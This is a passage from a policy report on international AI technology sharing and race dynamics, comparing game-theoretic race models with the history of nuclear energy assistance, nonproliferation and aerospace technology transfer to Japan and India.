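| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | Leader defects |
| 4 | 12% | 7.8 | −1.3 | Leader defects |

The gains are the difference between keeping the deal and racing, counted over the whole future. The leader's gains are calculated from the moment when it has just made a discovery and has to decide whether to share it.

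By keeping the deal, the laggard saves 1.25 a period in research and failures but gives up its chance of the prize. The savings are worth more than that chance at a gap of 2, but not at a gap of 1. If the leader withholds a unit, it keeps the 9 but starts a race that it might lose. At a gap of 3, it prefers to take that risk, because withholding would put it four units ahead with only a 12% chance of losing.

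Under the deal, the laggard still loses 4 a period once the leader succeeds. It accepts this only because it would probably lose a race anyway. The leader does not have to share anything after succeeding, because the game is then over.

### Hopeless laggards and the Goldilocks range

Stafford and Trager show that a big enough gap prevents a race by itself only if the benefit of ordinary discoveries is below a certain threshold. In that case, a state with almost no chance of winning gives up, which they call the Hopeless Laggard effect.

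In the worked case, the benefit is above the threshold. Even a laggard with no hope of the prize never stops, because it has a 0.4 chance of a discovery worth about 8.6 to it, an expected gain of 3.4, and its research costs only 1.25. With the other settings unchanged, the benefit per unit would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.33 before a distant laggard gave up by itself. Between 0.33 and 0.5, the laggard would want to keep going, but the leader would share knowledge to stop it, only to avoid the failures the laggard would cause. Above 0.5, a leader that is far enough ahead would rather accept those failures than share.

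That leaves the Goldilocks effect, in which the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Four conditions together are enough to produce it:

- Discoveries are frequent enough.
- The benefit of each one is in a middle range, above the threshold for the Hopeless Laggard effect.
- The chance that any one discovery leads to transformative AI is low enough.
- The difference between winning and losing the race is large enough.

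The last condition matters because high stakes frighten the leader into sharing. This is surprising, since high stakes seem likely to make states less cooperative. In the worked case, if the cost of losing falls from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts the deal but the leader refuses it, whatever the gap. If ordinary discoveries are too valuable, no gap produces a deal. Stafford and Trager proved the Hopeless Laggard result, but they derived the Goldilocks conditions partly from numerical calculations, so those conditions are less general.

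### When catching up makes a race safer

In that model, every attempt at research carries the same risk. In practice a state can be careful or cut corners, and its choice may change as it catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), also a preliminary draft, studies this choice.

In the model, two states compete to deploy a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Once a state fully understands the technology, it can deploy it without risk. Until then, it can wait, deploy a weak version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race reduces a state's payoff by a smaller amount, called enmity, which measures how much it would hate to see its rival win.

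Suppose a laggard is certain to lose unless it deploys its technology now. In this invented example, deploying has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a 30% chance of winning and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. If enmity is 0.5, the laggard's expected loss is 0.5 if it waits and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 if it deploys, so it deploys. If enmity is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 if it waits and 0.22 if it deploys, so it waits.

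Now suppose the laggard catches up and can deploy the same technology with only a 1% chance of disaster. The hostile state was going to deploy it anyway, so catching up makes the world safer. The friendlier state was not going to deploy it while behind, but may now that the danger to itself is so small, which would raise the risk above zero.

Stafford and colleagues find that, over a wide range of settings, a gap is more dangerous than a tie if the states are very hostile and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance. If either condition fails, a tie is usually more dangerous. A laggard whose technology is too weak to compete stays out of the race however hostile it is. Helping it part of the way could therefore be the worst choice, because it would then have just enough capability to gamble.

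In the model, sharing safety research can also increase the total risk of disaster. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions whenever the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Slightly above that, the laggard does not deploy its most powerful version. Safety research that cut the chance from 18% to 16% would therefore increase the total risk. But lower enmity never increases the risk in this model. If sharing AI makes two governments less hostile, the reduced hostility could improve safety more than the change in the gap between them does.

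### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models focus more on whether competitors would ever slow down voluntarily. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to full. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

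In the cooperative equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up. A leader that is not too far beyond the safety threshold eventually pauses, and once the two are level, they advance together no faster than safety knowledge does. Whether this can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' full speed. If the constant rate of danger is below (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5, firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain restraint. Between 0.5 and (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1, constant racing and restraint can both be stable. Above 1, constant racing cannot be stable.

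In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint requires the leader to let its rival catch up, whereas Stafford and Trager's deal keeps the laggard permanently behind. A government that shares AI to preserve its lead may therefore be ruling out one way for the two sides to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh also show that restraint is harder if firms can hide new AI models for a long time before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Their analysis covers firms that don't share technology, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China.

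*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the less comforting result that a state far behind its rival may be less willing to pause than one that is level with it. In the paper's model, two states choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the case with the highest stakes and little technological uncertainty, the equations imply that two equal states would both keep to a pause if a catastrophe were at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state very far behind would keep to it only if a catastrophe were 4.2 times as bad. The leader may therefore pause while the laggard races, an outcome the paper calls Subversion.

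This seems to contradict the idea of a hopeless laggard because the two models make different assumptions about money. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing costs nothing, so a state with a tiny chance of winning may as well try. In Stafford and Trager's model, research has to pay for itself. Because frontier research is so expensive, their assumption is much more realistic for a poor country.

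Other recent work does not address catching up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, models a winner-takes-all race between two identical players.

### How well the assumptions hold

The weakest assumption here is that the laggard has only one possible supplier. In the worked case, suppose the United States and a laggard have a stable deal at a gap of 2, and a Chinese company then publishes an open-weight model, with a paper on how it was trained, that gives the laggard one more unit. The gap falls to 1 and the laggard now prefers to race, so the deal collapses even though the United States has kept its word. A second supplier also gives the laggard an alternative if the first one cheats, which makes dependence less frightening but reduces what the first supplier can ask for in return.

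A constant gap would be hard to maintain even without other suppliers. Nobody can measure AI knowledge in units. Stafford and Trager leave that problem aside, though they suggest that a leader could share everything it had discovered up to a certain date. Recipients also differ in their ability to use what they receive, so the same document might bring South Korea a full step closer to the leader without helping Malawi catch up.

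The deal also bars the laggard from doing any research, a much stricter condition than any current programme imposes. Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice a laggard could work in related areas that did not bring it too close to the forbidden technology. That line would be hard to draw when the same engineers and chips can be used for both kinds of work. Stafford and Trager also test a version in which the laggard can do research in secret. In some settings, the temptation to cheat makes the deal fail. In others, such as when transformative AI is far off or failures are very damaging, the deal holds even if the leader cannot check for cheating.

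The model may overstate how much the leader loses by sharing. In the model, the benefit of each unit is a fixed sum, so whatever the laggard gains, the leader loses. This is reasonable for military technology or for companies competing for the same customers. But a clinic in Ghana that uses AI to read X-rays takes nothing from a clinic in Ohio. Where sharing creates new value, the leader loses less than 0.45 per unit, and deals should be possible over a wider range of gaps.

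Finally, the model applies only to recipients that could take part in a race, and few countries could. Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* cites Oxford Internet Institute research that found public AI compute in only 34 countries, 24 of which had compute suitable for training. Many of those 24 could not afford to train anything near a frontier model.

### A poor state far behind and a large state close behind

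The models suggest that a moderate amount of help will not lead a country such as Malawi to start a race, because it would still be far behind and unable to afford the research. A supplier that refuses to help Malawi for fear of creating a rival is therefore probably making a mistake.

Malawi's weakness also means that nobody needs to pay it to stay out of the race. It would give up almost nothing by promising never to train a frontier model, and the supplier would gain just as little from the promise. If the supplier later lost interest, Malawi could not threaten to race. It would have to rely on the supplier's commercial interests and reputation, or on another supplier's offer. It therefore has good reason to prefer help that nobody can take back, such as downloadable models and training for its engineers.

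A large state close behind the leader is in a much stronger position, because it can ask for a lot in return for restraint and the leader has a reason to keep sharing. But the deal becomes less attractive to the recipient as it catches up. It may decide that it can win if the leader shares too quickly, while sharing too slowly weakens its threat and will tempt the leader to stop. China is the only country that is clearly this close to the United States, and it also supplies AI itself.

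India falls between these two cases. The race models suggest that such a state may have a reason to invest in its own AI even if foreign AI is better and cheaper, because getting closer to the leader would give the leader a reason to offer it something in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager see something similar in the negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states capable of building a bomb insisted on help with civilian nuclear power before agreeing not to build one.

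## Nuclear energy: assistance, weapons programmes and new exporters

Governments have shared nuclear technology for more than seventy years while trying to stop recipients from turning it into weapons. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to a common stock, which an international agency would make available for peaceful uses. The stock stayed small, but the agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under its Atoms for Peace programme, the United States supplied developing countries with small research reactors, fuel and training for their scientists.

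Some of these countries wanted power stations, which the United States was reluctant to provide. A review in E-International Relations of a critical history of the programme describes it as an "empty promise" to Asian and African countries. According to the review, the programme treated atomic electricity as suitable for the white world, while poorer countries would get help with disease and food shortages.

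### The treaty bargain

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. An enrichment plant raises that share to 3–5% for most power stations, and the same machines can raise it to the 90% or so that weapon designers prefer. Plutonium forms in a running reactor, but it stays in the used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. A country with only reactors can therefore generate electricity but cannot make material for a bomb, so suppliers have been much more willing to sell reactors than enrichment or reprocessing plants.

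The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, turned Eisenhower's idea into a bargain. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised to work towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire them and to let IAEA inspectors check that it was not diverting civilian material to weapons. In return, the treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchange equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. The inspectors compare a country's records of its nuclear material with what they weigh, sample and film. Unlike the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model, a member can do as much civilian research as it likes.

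The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not specify whether the right to nuclear energy includes enrichment and reprocessing. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) reports that American governments have usually neither acknowledged nor denied such a right. A member can therefore legally build an enrichment plant, under inspection, and be much closer to a bomb if it later leaves the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

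### Does civilian help spread weapons?

Political scientists disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance encourages weapons programmes. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compiled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and he concludes that no assistance is "proliferation-proof". His explanation is that civilian help makes a bomb cheaper and easier to build, so a government that feels threatened is more tempted to try.

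In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) counted a much narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive assistance. It includes help designing or building a bomb, supplies of large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Of the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help. Kroenig modelled statistically how a country's risk of acquiring the bomb in a given year varies with its circumstances, and estimated that sensitive assistance raised that risk by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been.

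These cases make a large effect plausible. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a bomb design and trained its scientists, and by 1967 Israel had assembled a weapon. Experienced people mattered as much as equipment. Centrifuge enrichment requires spinning metal cylinders at about 300 metres per second, and beginners often crash them. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Iraq, which had much less help, tried several methods over ten years without success.

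Sensitive assistance does not always lead to a bomb, however. Japan, Brazil and Egypt are among the twelve recipients on Kroenig's list, but none of them has ever built one. Six of the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons by 2000 did so without sensitive assistance.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in a published *Correspondence*, and Fuhrmann replied. The main disagreement is over training and ordinary reactors, which Fuhrmann considers dangerous and Kroenig's own study leaves out. Other research falls between the two positions. In a collection introduced by Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own technical aid. They found that states receiving the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons, which the agency's inspectors are supposed to prevent.

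#### Power stations and weapons

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2017) compared countries that had a nuclear energy programme with those that did not. He counted a country as having a programme if it was building or running at least one reactor that generates electricity. A country-year in the table is one country in one year.

| | Energy programme | No energy programme |
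|---|---|---|
| New weapons programmes, 1954–2000 | 4 in 780 country-years (0.51%) | 11 in 5,418 country-years (0.20%) |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| American intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of a weapons programme in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

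In the first row, the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme is two and a half times as high in countries with an energy programme, which seems to support Fuhrmann. But these countries also tend to be richer and more industrial. Once Miller allowed for this, their odds of starting a weapons programme were only 40% higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. Argentina was the only country that had a working power reactor before it sought weapons, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted them.

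The other rows suggest why an energy programme might not help a country that wants a bomb. A power station is easy to see and involves years of dealings with foreign companies, so intelligence agencies have many chances to notice something wrong. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because its electricity may depend on imported fuel. Miller argues that these political obstacles roughly cancel out the technical advantage.

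He points out that his evidence for the first restraint may be skewed, because it comes from sixty declassified assessments and a government may be slower to declassify its mistakes. The energy group also had only four new weapons programmes, so he could easily have missed a moderate increase in risk.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different kinds of help. Training and small reactors may raise the risk, as Fuhrmann found, while large power stations may add enough scrutiny and dependence to cancel the increase. Kroenig's result is the easiest to explain, because a reprocessing plant gives a country with reactors the means it lacks to separate plutonium from spent fuel.

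### Threatened states ask for more help

Even a strong correlation between foreign nuclear help and weapons programmes might not mean that the help caused the programmes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 states face a serious military threat and another 100 do not, and that 80 of the threatened states and 20 of the safe ones get help. Suppose also that 40% of threatened states start a weapons programme whether or not they get help, and that no safe state does. Then 32 of the 100 states with help will start a programme, compared with 8 of the 100 without it, so help will appear to quadruple the risk even though it has no effect.

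Fuhrmann tried to separate the effect of nuclear aid from countries' reasons for seeking it by adjusting for other known causes of weapons programmes and by studying India and Pakistan in more detail. His later book, *Atomic Assistance*, also reports that the effect is strongest when an international crisis follows the aid. A later crisis cannot explain why a country asked for help, unless its government saw the crisis coming.

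In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann also found that suppliers favour their allies, states that share their enemies and, if the suppliers are democracies, other democracies. This could bias the results in either direction, because an ally that trusts a nuclear power to defend it has less need for its own bomb, whereas a state that shares a dangerous enemy with the supplier may have more.

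Kroenig used matching, which compares each recipient with a non-recipient of similar income, industry, rivalries and alliances. This raised the estimated effect to more than 1,200%. But matching can only balance what a researcher can measure, and nobody has a good measure of how badly a leader wants a bomb. When he instead considered only the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, the effect fell to 338%, which still means that help multiplied the risk more than fourfold. That is probably the fairer comparison, because all of those countries wanted a bomb to some extent.

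Selection could hide a real effect in Miller's study, since suppliers might refuse to build power stations in the countries most likely to misuse them. He found two serious attempts to prevent construction, against Libya and Iran, and only the one against Libya worked. Both countries had already started weapons programmes. He also accepts that countries that choose nuclear energy might be less interested in weapons for reasons his data do not capture.

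### India's 1974 test

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, known as CIRUS, as part of an aid programme for Asia. The United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes only, but the IAEA did not exist yet, and the agreement gave Canada no right to inspect the reactor. CIRUS started up in 1960.

CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so India did not need anyone to enrich its fuel, and its engineers soon learned to make the fuel rods themselves. In the mid-1960s, India opened a reprocessing plant near the reactor that could separate plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. It built the plant using published American methods and help from an American engineering company. By then India also had a strong reason to want a bomb, because it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China had tested its first nuclear weapon in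 1964.

In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India exploded a nuclear device. India did so on May 18, 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and the original promise had not defined "peaceful". The term had some basis at the time, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosives for digging canals and stimulating gas wells.

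Kroenig's list of sensitive assistance leaves out India because CIRUS was an ordinary research reactor. Miller counts India as a country with an energy programme because of its power stations, not CIRUS. India, the best-known case of civilian help leading to a bomb, therefore supports Fuhrmann's broad definition of dangerous help. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a country buys a modern power station subject to inspection.

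Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976. India had to finish a half-built Canadian power reactor on its own, which took until 1981, and then built a long series of reactors based on the same design. The loss of aid slowed the Indian industry but also forced it to learn. American leverage also proved weak. The United States had built two reactors at Tarapur that ran on American enriched uranium, and it stopped supplying fuel after Congress passed a stricter law in 1978. France took over the supply in 1982.

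The test led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agree on common conditions for sales. Since 1992 the group has required most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones. In 2008 it exempted India from this rule, which let India buy foreign reactors and fuel in return for opening its civilian reactors to inspectors. India thus obtained much of what the treaty offered its members, after refusing to join for forty years. By then it had tested more weapons, and the United States wanted it as a partner against China.

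### South Korea's reactor exports

South Korea also started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, shortly before it began building its first power station, and negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold a reactor. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, abandoned the plan to buy the French plant in 1976 and ended the weapons programme in the late 1970s.

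South Korea then learned to build reactors in much the same way as Hyundai learned to build cars. The American company Westinghouse delivered the first one, Kori-1, as a finished plant that began commercial operation in 1978. For the next group of reactors, South Korea managed the projects itself and gave Korean companies more of the work. In 1987 it signed a contract with another American company, Combustion Engineering, which agreed to transfer its designs and computer codes and provide training. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so suppliers had to offer unusually generous terms to win this contract.

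Korean engineers adapted the American design into a standard model and then into a larger one, the APR1400. In December 2009 a group led by the state-owned utility KEPCO won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four of these reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates. It beat a French group and an alliance of America's General Electric and Japan's Hitachi. The last of the four entered commercial operation in 2024.

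South Korea thus became a serious commercial rival to its teachers about thirty years after it opened its first plant, without leaving the treaty. It was still not entirely independent, because the Korean companies bought some components and services for Barakah from Westinghouse, which had by then acquired Combustion Engineering's nuclear business and with it the rights to the original design.

#### The dispute with Westinghouse

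In October 2022 Westinghouse sued KEPCO and its subsidiary KHNP in an American court. It argued that the APR1400 contained technology Westinghouse had licensed, and that the Korean companies therefore needed American permission to sell it to Poland, the Czech Republic and other countries. The court dismissed the case in September 2023 because only the US government can enforce the export rules. It did not decide who owned the technology, and the companies continued their dispute in arbitration.

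The conflict became urgent in July 2024, when the Czech government chose KHNP to build two reactors and Westinghouse challenged the decision. The companies settled in January 2025 and kept the terms secret. KHNP signed the Czech contract, worth about $19 billion, in June 2025.

In August 2025, Korean newspapers published what they said were the terms. For each reactor they export over the next fifty years, the Korean companies would reportedly buy $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse and pay it another $175 million in licence fees. They would also leave North America, Japan and most of Europe to Westinghouse. If these figures are right, Westinghouse would receive about 9% of the price of each Czech reactor, although some of that would pay for useful work. KHNP had already withdrawn from bidding in Sweden and the Netherlands.

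South Korea can design, build and run reactors well enough to compete with other suppliers, but a supplier whose technology it licensed in the 1980s can still influence where it sells them. That influence came from property rights and export law, which matter most to a country that wants to sell openly to cautious customers. They would have done little to stop a secret weapons programme.

South Korea's growing strength has also helped it reopen the terms of its nuclear agreement with the United States, which has long prevented it from enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel without American consent. In November 2025 the White House said it supported a process that would lead to South Korea doing both for peaceful purposes. South Korea had few alternatives in the 1970s, but by 2025 it was a major exporter, a large investor in American industry and an ally that Washington did not want to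 lose.

### Fuel, consent and contracts to operate

A nuclear power station may run for sixty years, but it needs new fuel every one or two years. This gives a supplier leverage long after it has handed over the plant. According to Miller, 31 countries had nuclear power stations in 2017, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common kind.

Sweden began its nuclear programme in the late 1940s partly to obtain plutonium for a bomb. By 1963 its officials had found that light-water reactors running on enriched American uranium would be cheaper than reactors running on natural uranium. The United States deliberately kept the price of its fuel low to encourage countries to make this choice, and the fuel came with inspections. As Sweden came to rely on American technology, it could less easily build a bomb without damaging its electricity supply. This is an example of Hirschman's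 point about generous trade, because the low price helped give the United States its power as a supplier.

Taiwan faced a more direct threat. It had started a weapons programme shortly before it began building power stations, and it imported more than 80% of its energy. Most officials at a 1977 meeting said that Taiwan had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

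Fuel was only one source of pressure in these cases. Taiwan and South Korea also relied on the United States for their defence, and Miller argues that the threat of losing that protection was key to the outcome. The Federation of American Scientists likewise attributes allies' restraint to American defence commitments as well as pressure. A supplier that could threaten only to withhold fuel would probably have achieved less. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all built bombs despite having energy programmes. The United States did not impose sanctions on France, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other goals seemed more important.

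#### Consent rights and the promise not to enrich

A supplier can also write limits into the original contract. American nuclear agreements normally require buyers to get US consent before reprocessing or enriching American material. Iran objected to such a condition in the 1970s, when the Shah planned a nuclear industry of 20,000 megawatts and expected to buy six to eight American reactors. American negotiators offered to look favourably on reprocessing if Iran did it in a plant owned jointly by several countries. Iran rejected this as an insult. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, supported the idea in public but privately called it a "fraud", because Iran could expel the foreign partners and keep the plant.

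American officials also worried that strict terms would send the Shah to France or West Germany. The two sides were still negotiating when he lost power. Cleary concludes from this and three other cases that American pressure worked best on leaders who thought that their relationship with Washington was vital and that making nuclear fuel would endanger it. Pressure often failed because American presidents were unwilling to risk other interests.

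The UAE accepted the strictest terms. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. It gave up little at the time, since it had no such plants and could buy fuel more cheaply than it could make it. It also obtained the right to reopen the terms if the United States gave another country in the Middle East a better deal. American officials came to call this arrangement the "gold standard". Miller advises against demanding it everywhere because buyers can turn to Russia, which does not ask for it.

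#### Russian plants on foreign soil

Russia offers buyers a different kind of security by taking over most of the work. Under a 2010 agreement, the Russian state company Rosatom pays for, builds, owns and operates four reactors at Akkuyu in Turkey. Turkey provides the site and has promised to buy about half the electricity for 15 years at 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Russia instead lends Egypt and Bangladesh most of the money for plants that they will own.

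Vernon's theory would predict that Turkey's bargaining position improves as Rosatom spends more, because the company cannot move the plant. But Turkey would still need fuel, spare parts and experienced operators to run it, which weakens any threat to seize it. Turkey could train operators in advance and find another fuel supplier, but both would take years. Ukraine began testing American-made fuel in its Soviet-designed reactors in 2005 and did not stop buying Russian fuel until 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion.

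Russia also has a long-standing policy of taking back used fuel from reactors it supplies. This makes the customer less likely to build a bomb, because the used fuel contains plutonium that could go into one. It also spares the customer from storing dangerous waste, which makes switching to another supplier less convenient. An arrangement that lowers the risk of weapons can therefore also increase dependence on the supplier.

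### The fuel bank

If countries want their own enrichment plants because they fear being cut off from fuel, a guaranteed supply might persuade some not to build them. The IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan for this reason. The investor Warren Buffett promised $50 million in 2006, on condition that governments add twice as much, and the United States, the European Union, the UAE, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed. The bank received its uranium in late 2019. It holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to fuel one large reactor for about three years.

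A country can draw on the bank if three conditions hold:

1. Its supply has failed for political or other exceptional reasons, and it cannot buy fuel on the market or from another government.
2. It has a full inspection agreement with the IAEA and the agency has found no diversion of material.
3. It pays the market price, so that the agency can replace what it sells.

The country does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium. Developing countries had objected to earlier proposals because they seemed to divide the world permanently into states that could make fuel and states that had to ask them for it.

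The bank covers only part of the risk. It stores enriched uranium as a chemical compound, which a factory still has to turn into fuel rods for a particular type of reactor. If the only company that makes those rods has cut the country off, the uranium is of little immediate use. The stock would also run out quickly if one supplier cut off several countries at once. No country is known to have drawn on the bank. Cleary pointed out before it opened that most countries could already buy fuel without difficulty, which suggests that its main value is reassurance.

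### Where AI differs

A promise not to pass on an AI model is much harder to check than a promise not to pass on plutonium. An inspector can weigh a stock of plutonium to tell if some is missing. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in hours without changing the original, so an inspector could not tell from the original how many copies exist.

Civilian and military uses of AI are also harder to tell apart than those of nuclear technology. Inspectors can check whether uranium is enriched to 4%, for a power station, or 90%, for a bomb. With AI, they have no similar physical difference to look for, because a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can find the same flaws in an enemy's software. A country may not need to build anything new to misuse the model.

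Advanced chips are the part of AI most like nuclear material, because few companies can make them, nobody can copy them like software, and large numbers of them need buildings and power supplies that outsiders can see. They give suppliers a different kind of leverage from fuel, because a reactor stops when its fuel runs out, whereas chips keep working for years after the supplier refuses to sell more. Hosted access can end immediately. Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 on the day of the American order, while a country that loses its fuel supplier usually has months before its reactor needs refuelling.

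Nuclear suppliers have agreed on common rules despite their rivalry. All five main reactor exporters, including China and Russia, belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States and China have no comparable agreement on selling AI, so a country that dislikes one supplier's conditions can often go to the other. American officials feared the Shah of Iran would do the same with nuclear suppliers.

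A reserve to protect against a supply cut-off is much cheaper to set up for AI models than for nuclear fuel. Stocking the fuel bank in Kazakhstan took 13 years and about $150 million. A ministry in Ghana could download an open-weight model in an afternoon and keep it on a disk, although it would still need chips to run it.

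## Aerospace: licensed production, refused technology and imported engines

Nuclear suppliers sell power stations but try to keep enrichment technology to themselves. Aircraft and rocket makers more often hand over part of the manufacturing, because governments that place large orders ask for it. Some of the countries that got this work became exporters, while others assembled foreign kits for years and learned little beyond that.

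Under licensed production, a manufacturer sells another company the right to build its product, usually with drawings, tools and training. The licensee often starts by assembling imported kits, then makes simple parts and later harder ones. An offset is work or investment that a government demands in return for an order. When Brazil bought F-5 fighters from the American company Northrop in the 1970s, for example, the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer got a contract to make parts for them and learned new ways of bonding metal.

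Both arrangements usually need an export licence, which is a government's permission to send goods or technical information abroad. A licence can cover a finished engine and exclude the drawings. It can also restrict resale, so a licensee may need further permission from the supplier's government before it exports what it has built.

### Japan's rockets

In 1966 American officials began to argue about whether to help Japan launch satellites. Sato and Takaya (2000) use declassified documents to describe the dispute in *Analysis of the Legal and Political Background to Cooperation*. The Defense Department wanted to discourage other countries from building launchers, and NASA worried that the technology would leak to China. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency favoured helping. It argued that Japan already had solid-fuel rockets and could turn them into nuclear-capable missiles within about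 three years without American help. Solid fuel suits missiles because it can be stored in them for years, ready to fire. The agency thought that help with liquid-fuel rockets might draw Japanese engineers towards a less dangerous technology and give the United States some influence over their work.

U. Alexis Johnson, the American ambassador to Japan, agreed. He thought it "much smarter to be in bed with Japan from the outset" than to let it develop a rocket that Americans knew nothing about. His side won, and the two governments exchanged notes on July 31, 1969. The United States would let its companies supply unclassified technology up to the level of the Thor-Delta, a reliable satellite launcher, but no re-entry technology, which a warhead needs to survive its fall through the atmosphere. Japan promised to use the technology only for peaceful purposes and not to pass it on without American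 agreement.

The first result was the N-I rocket, which flew in September 1975. Mitsubishi built its first stage under licence from McDonnell Douglas, and other Japanese companies built the main engine and boosters, also under licence. The second-stage engine was a Japanese design, according to *N-I, N-II, and H-I*, Forsyth's history of these rockets.

The two governments had not agreed which version of the Delta rocket their deal covered, and the Delta kept improving. In 1972 Japan asked for newer technology so that its next rocket, the N-II, could put 350 kilograms into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. The N-I could put only 130 kilograms there. At the end of 1973 the United States agreed to sell the hardware but not the know-how. The original agreement, *The exchange of notes in concerning the Cooperation Space Exploitation* (1969), had allowed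 hardware to be sold in place of know-how only "in exceptional cases".

Kissinger (1975), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 306*, then set firmer limits. The United States would share launcher manufacturing technology only up to the level of the 1969 Delta rocket, excluding guidance. Japan would also need American approval before launching satellites for anyone else. Kissinger asked the State Department and NASA to find the least upsetting way to tell the Japanese.

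The N-II flew eight times between 1981 and 1987 without a failure. But it made Japan more dependent on the United States, which supplied many of its parts already assembled. Sato and Takaya write that the limits forced Japanese officials to recognise that they would probably have to develop the technology themselves. The H-I, which first flew in 1986, had a new Japanese second stage on top of the licensed first stage. The H-II, which first flew in February 1994, used only Japanese technology, so Japan no longer needed American approval to launch for other countries.

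Few customers booked launches. A launch cost about $190 million (19 billion yen), partly because the yen had more than doubled against the dollar since planning began. The American company Hughes booked ten launches in 1996 but cancelled the contract after failures in 1998 and 1999. Japan did sell some hardware to the country it had learned from. Mitsubishi built a fuel tank and the upper stage for Boeing's Delta III.

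American help and limits both contributed to the H-II. Krige, Callahan and Maharaj (2013), in *NASA and the Politics of Delta Launch Vehicle Technology Transfer to Japan*, credit Japan's experience with Delta technology for enabling it to develop the H series. The limits then gave Japan a reason to use that experience. The arms-control benefit is harder to establish. Japan has never built nuclear missiles, but it also has American military protection, and its scientists later built a much larger solid-fuel rocket, the M-V, which first flew in 1997.

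### India's launcher and the Agni missile

India's first launcher drew on similar foreign help and did lead to a missile. In 1963–64 A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, an Indian engineer who later became the country's president, trained for four months in the United States. He visited the NASA centres where engineers had conceived and were flying the Scout, a small solid-fuel satellite launcher. In 1965 India asked NASA what it would cost to build an Indian version. NASA replied that transferring the technology would need State Department approval, but it sent unclassified reports on the design.

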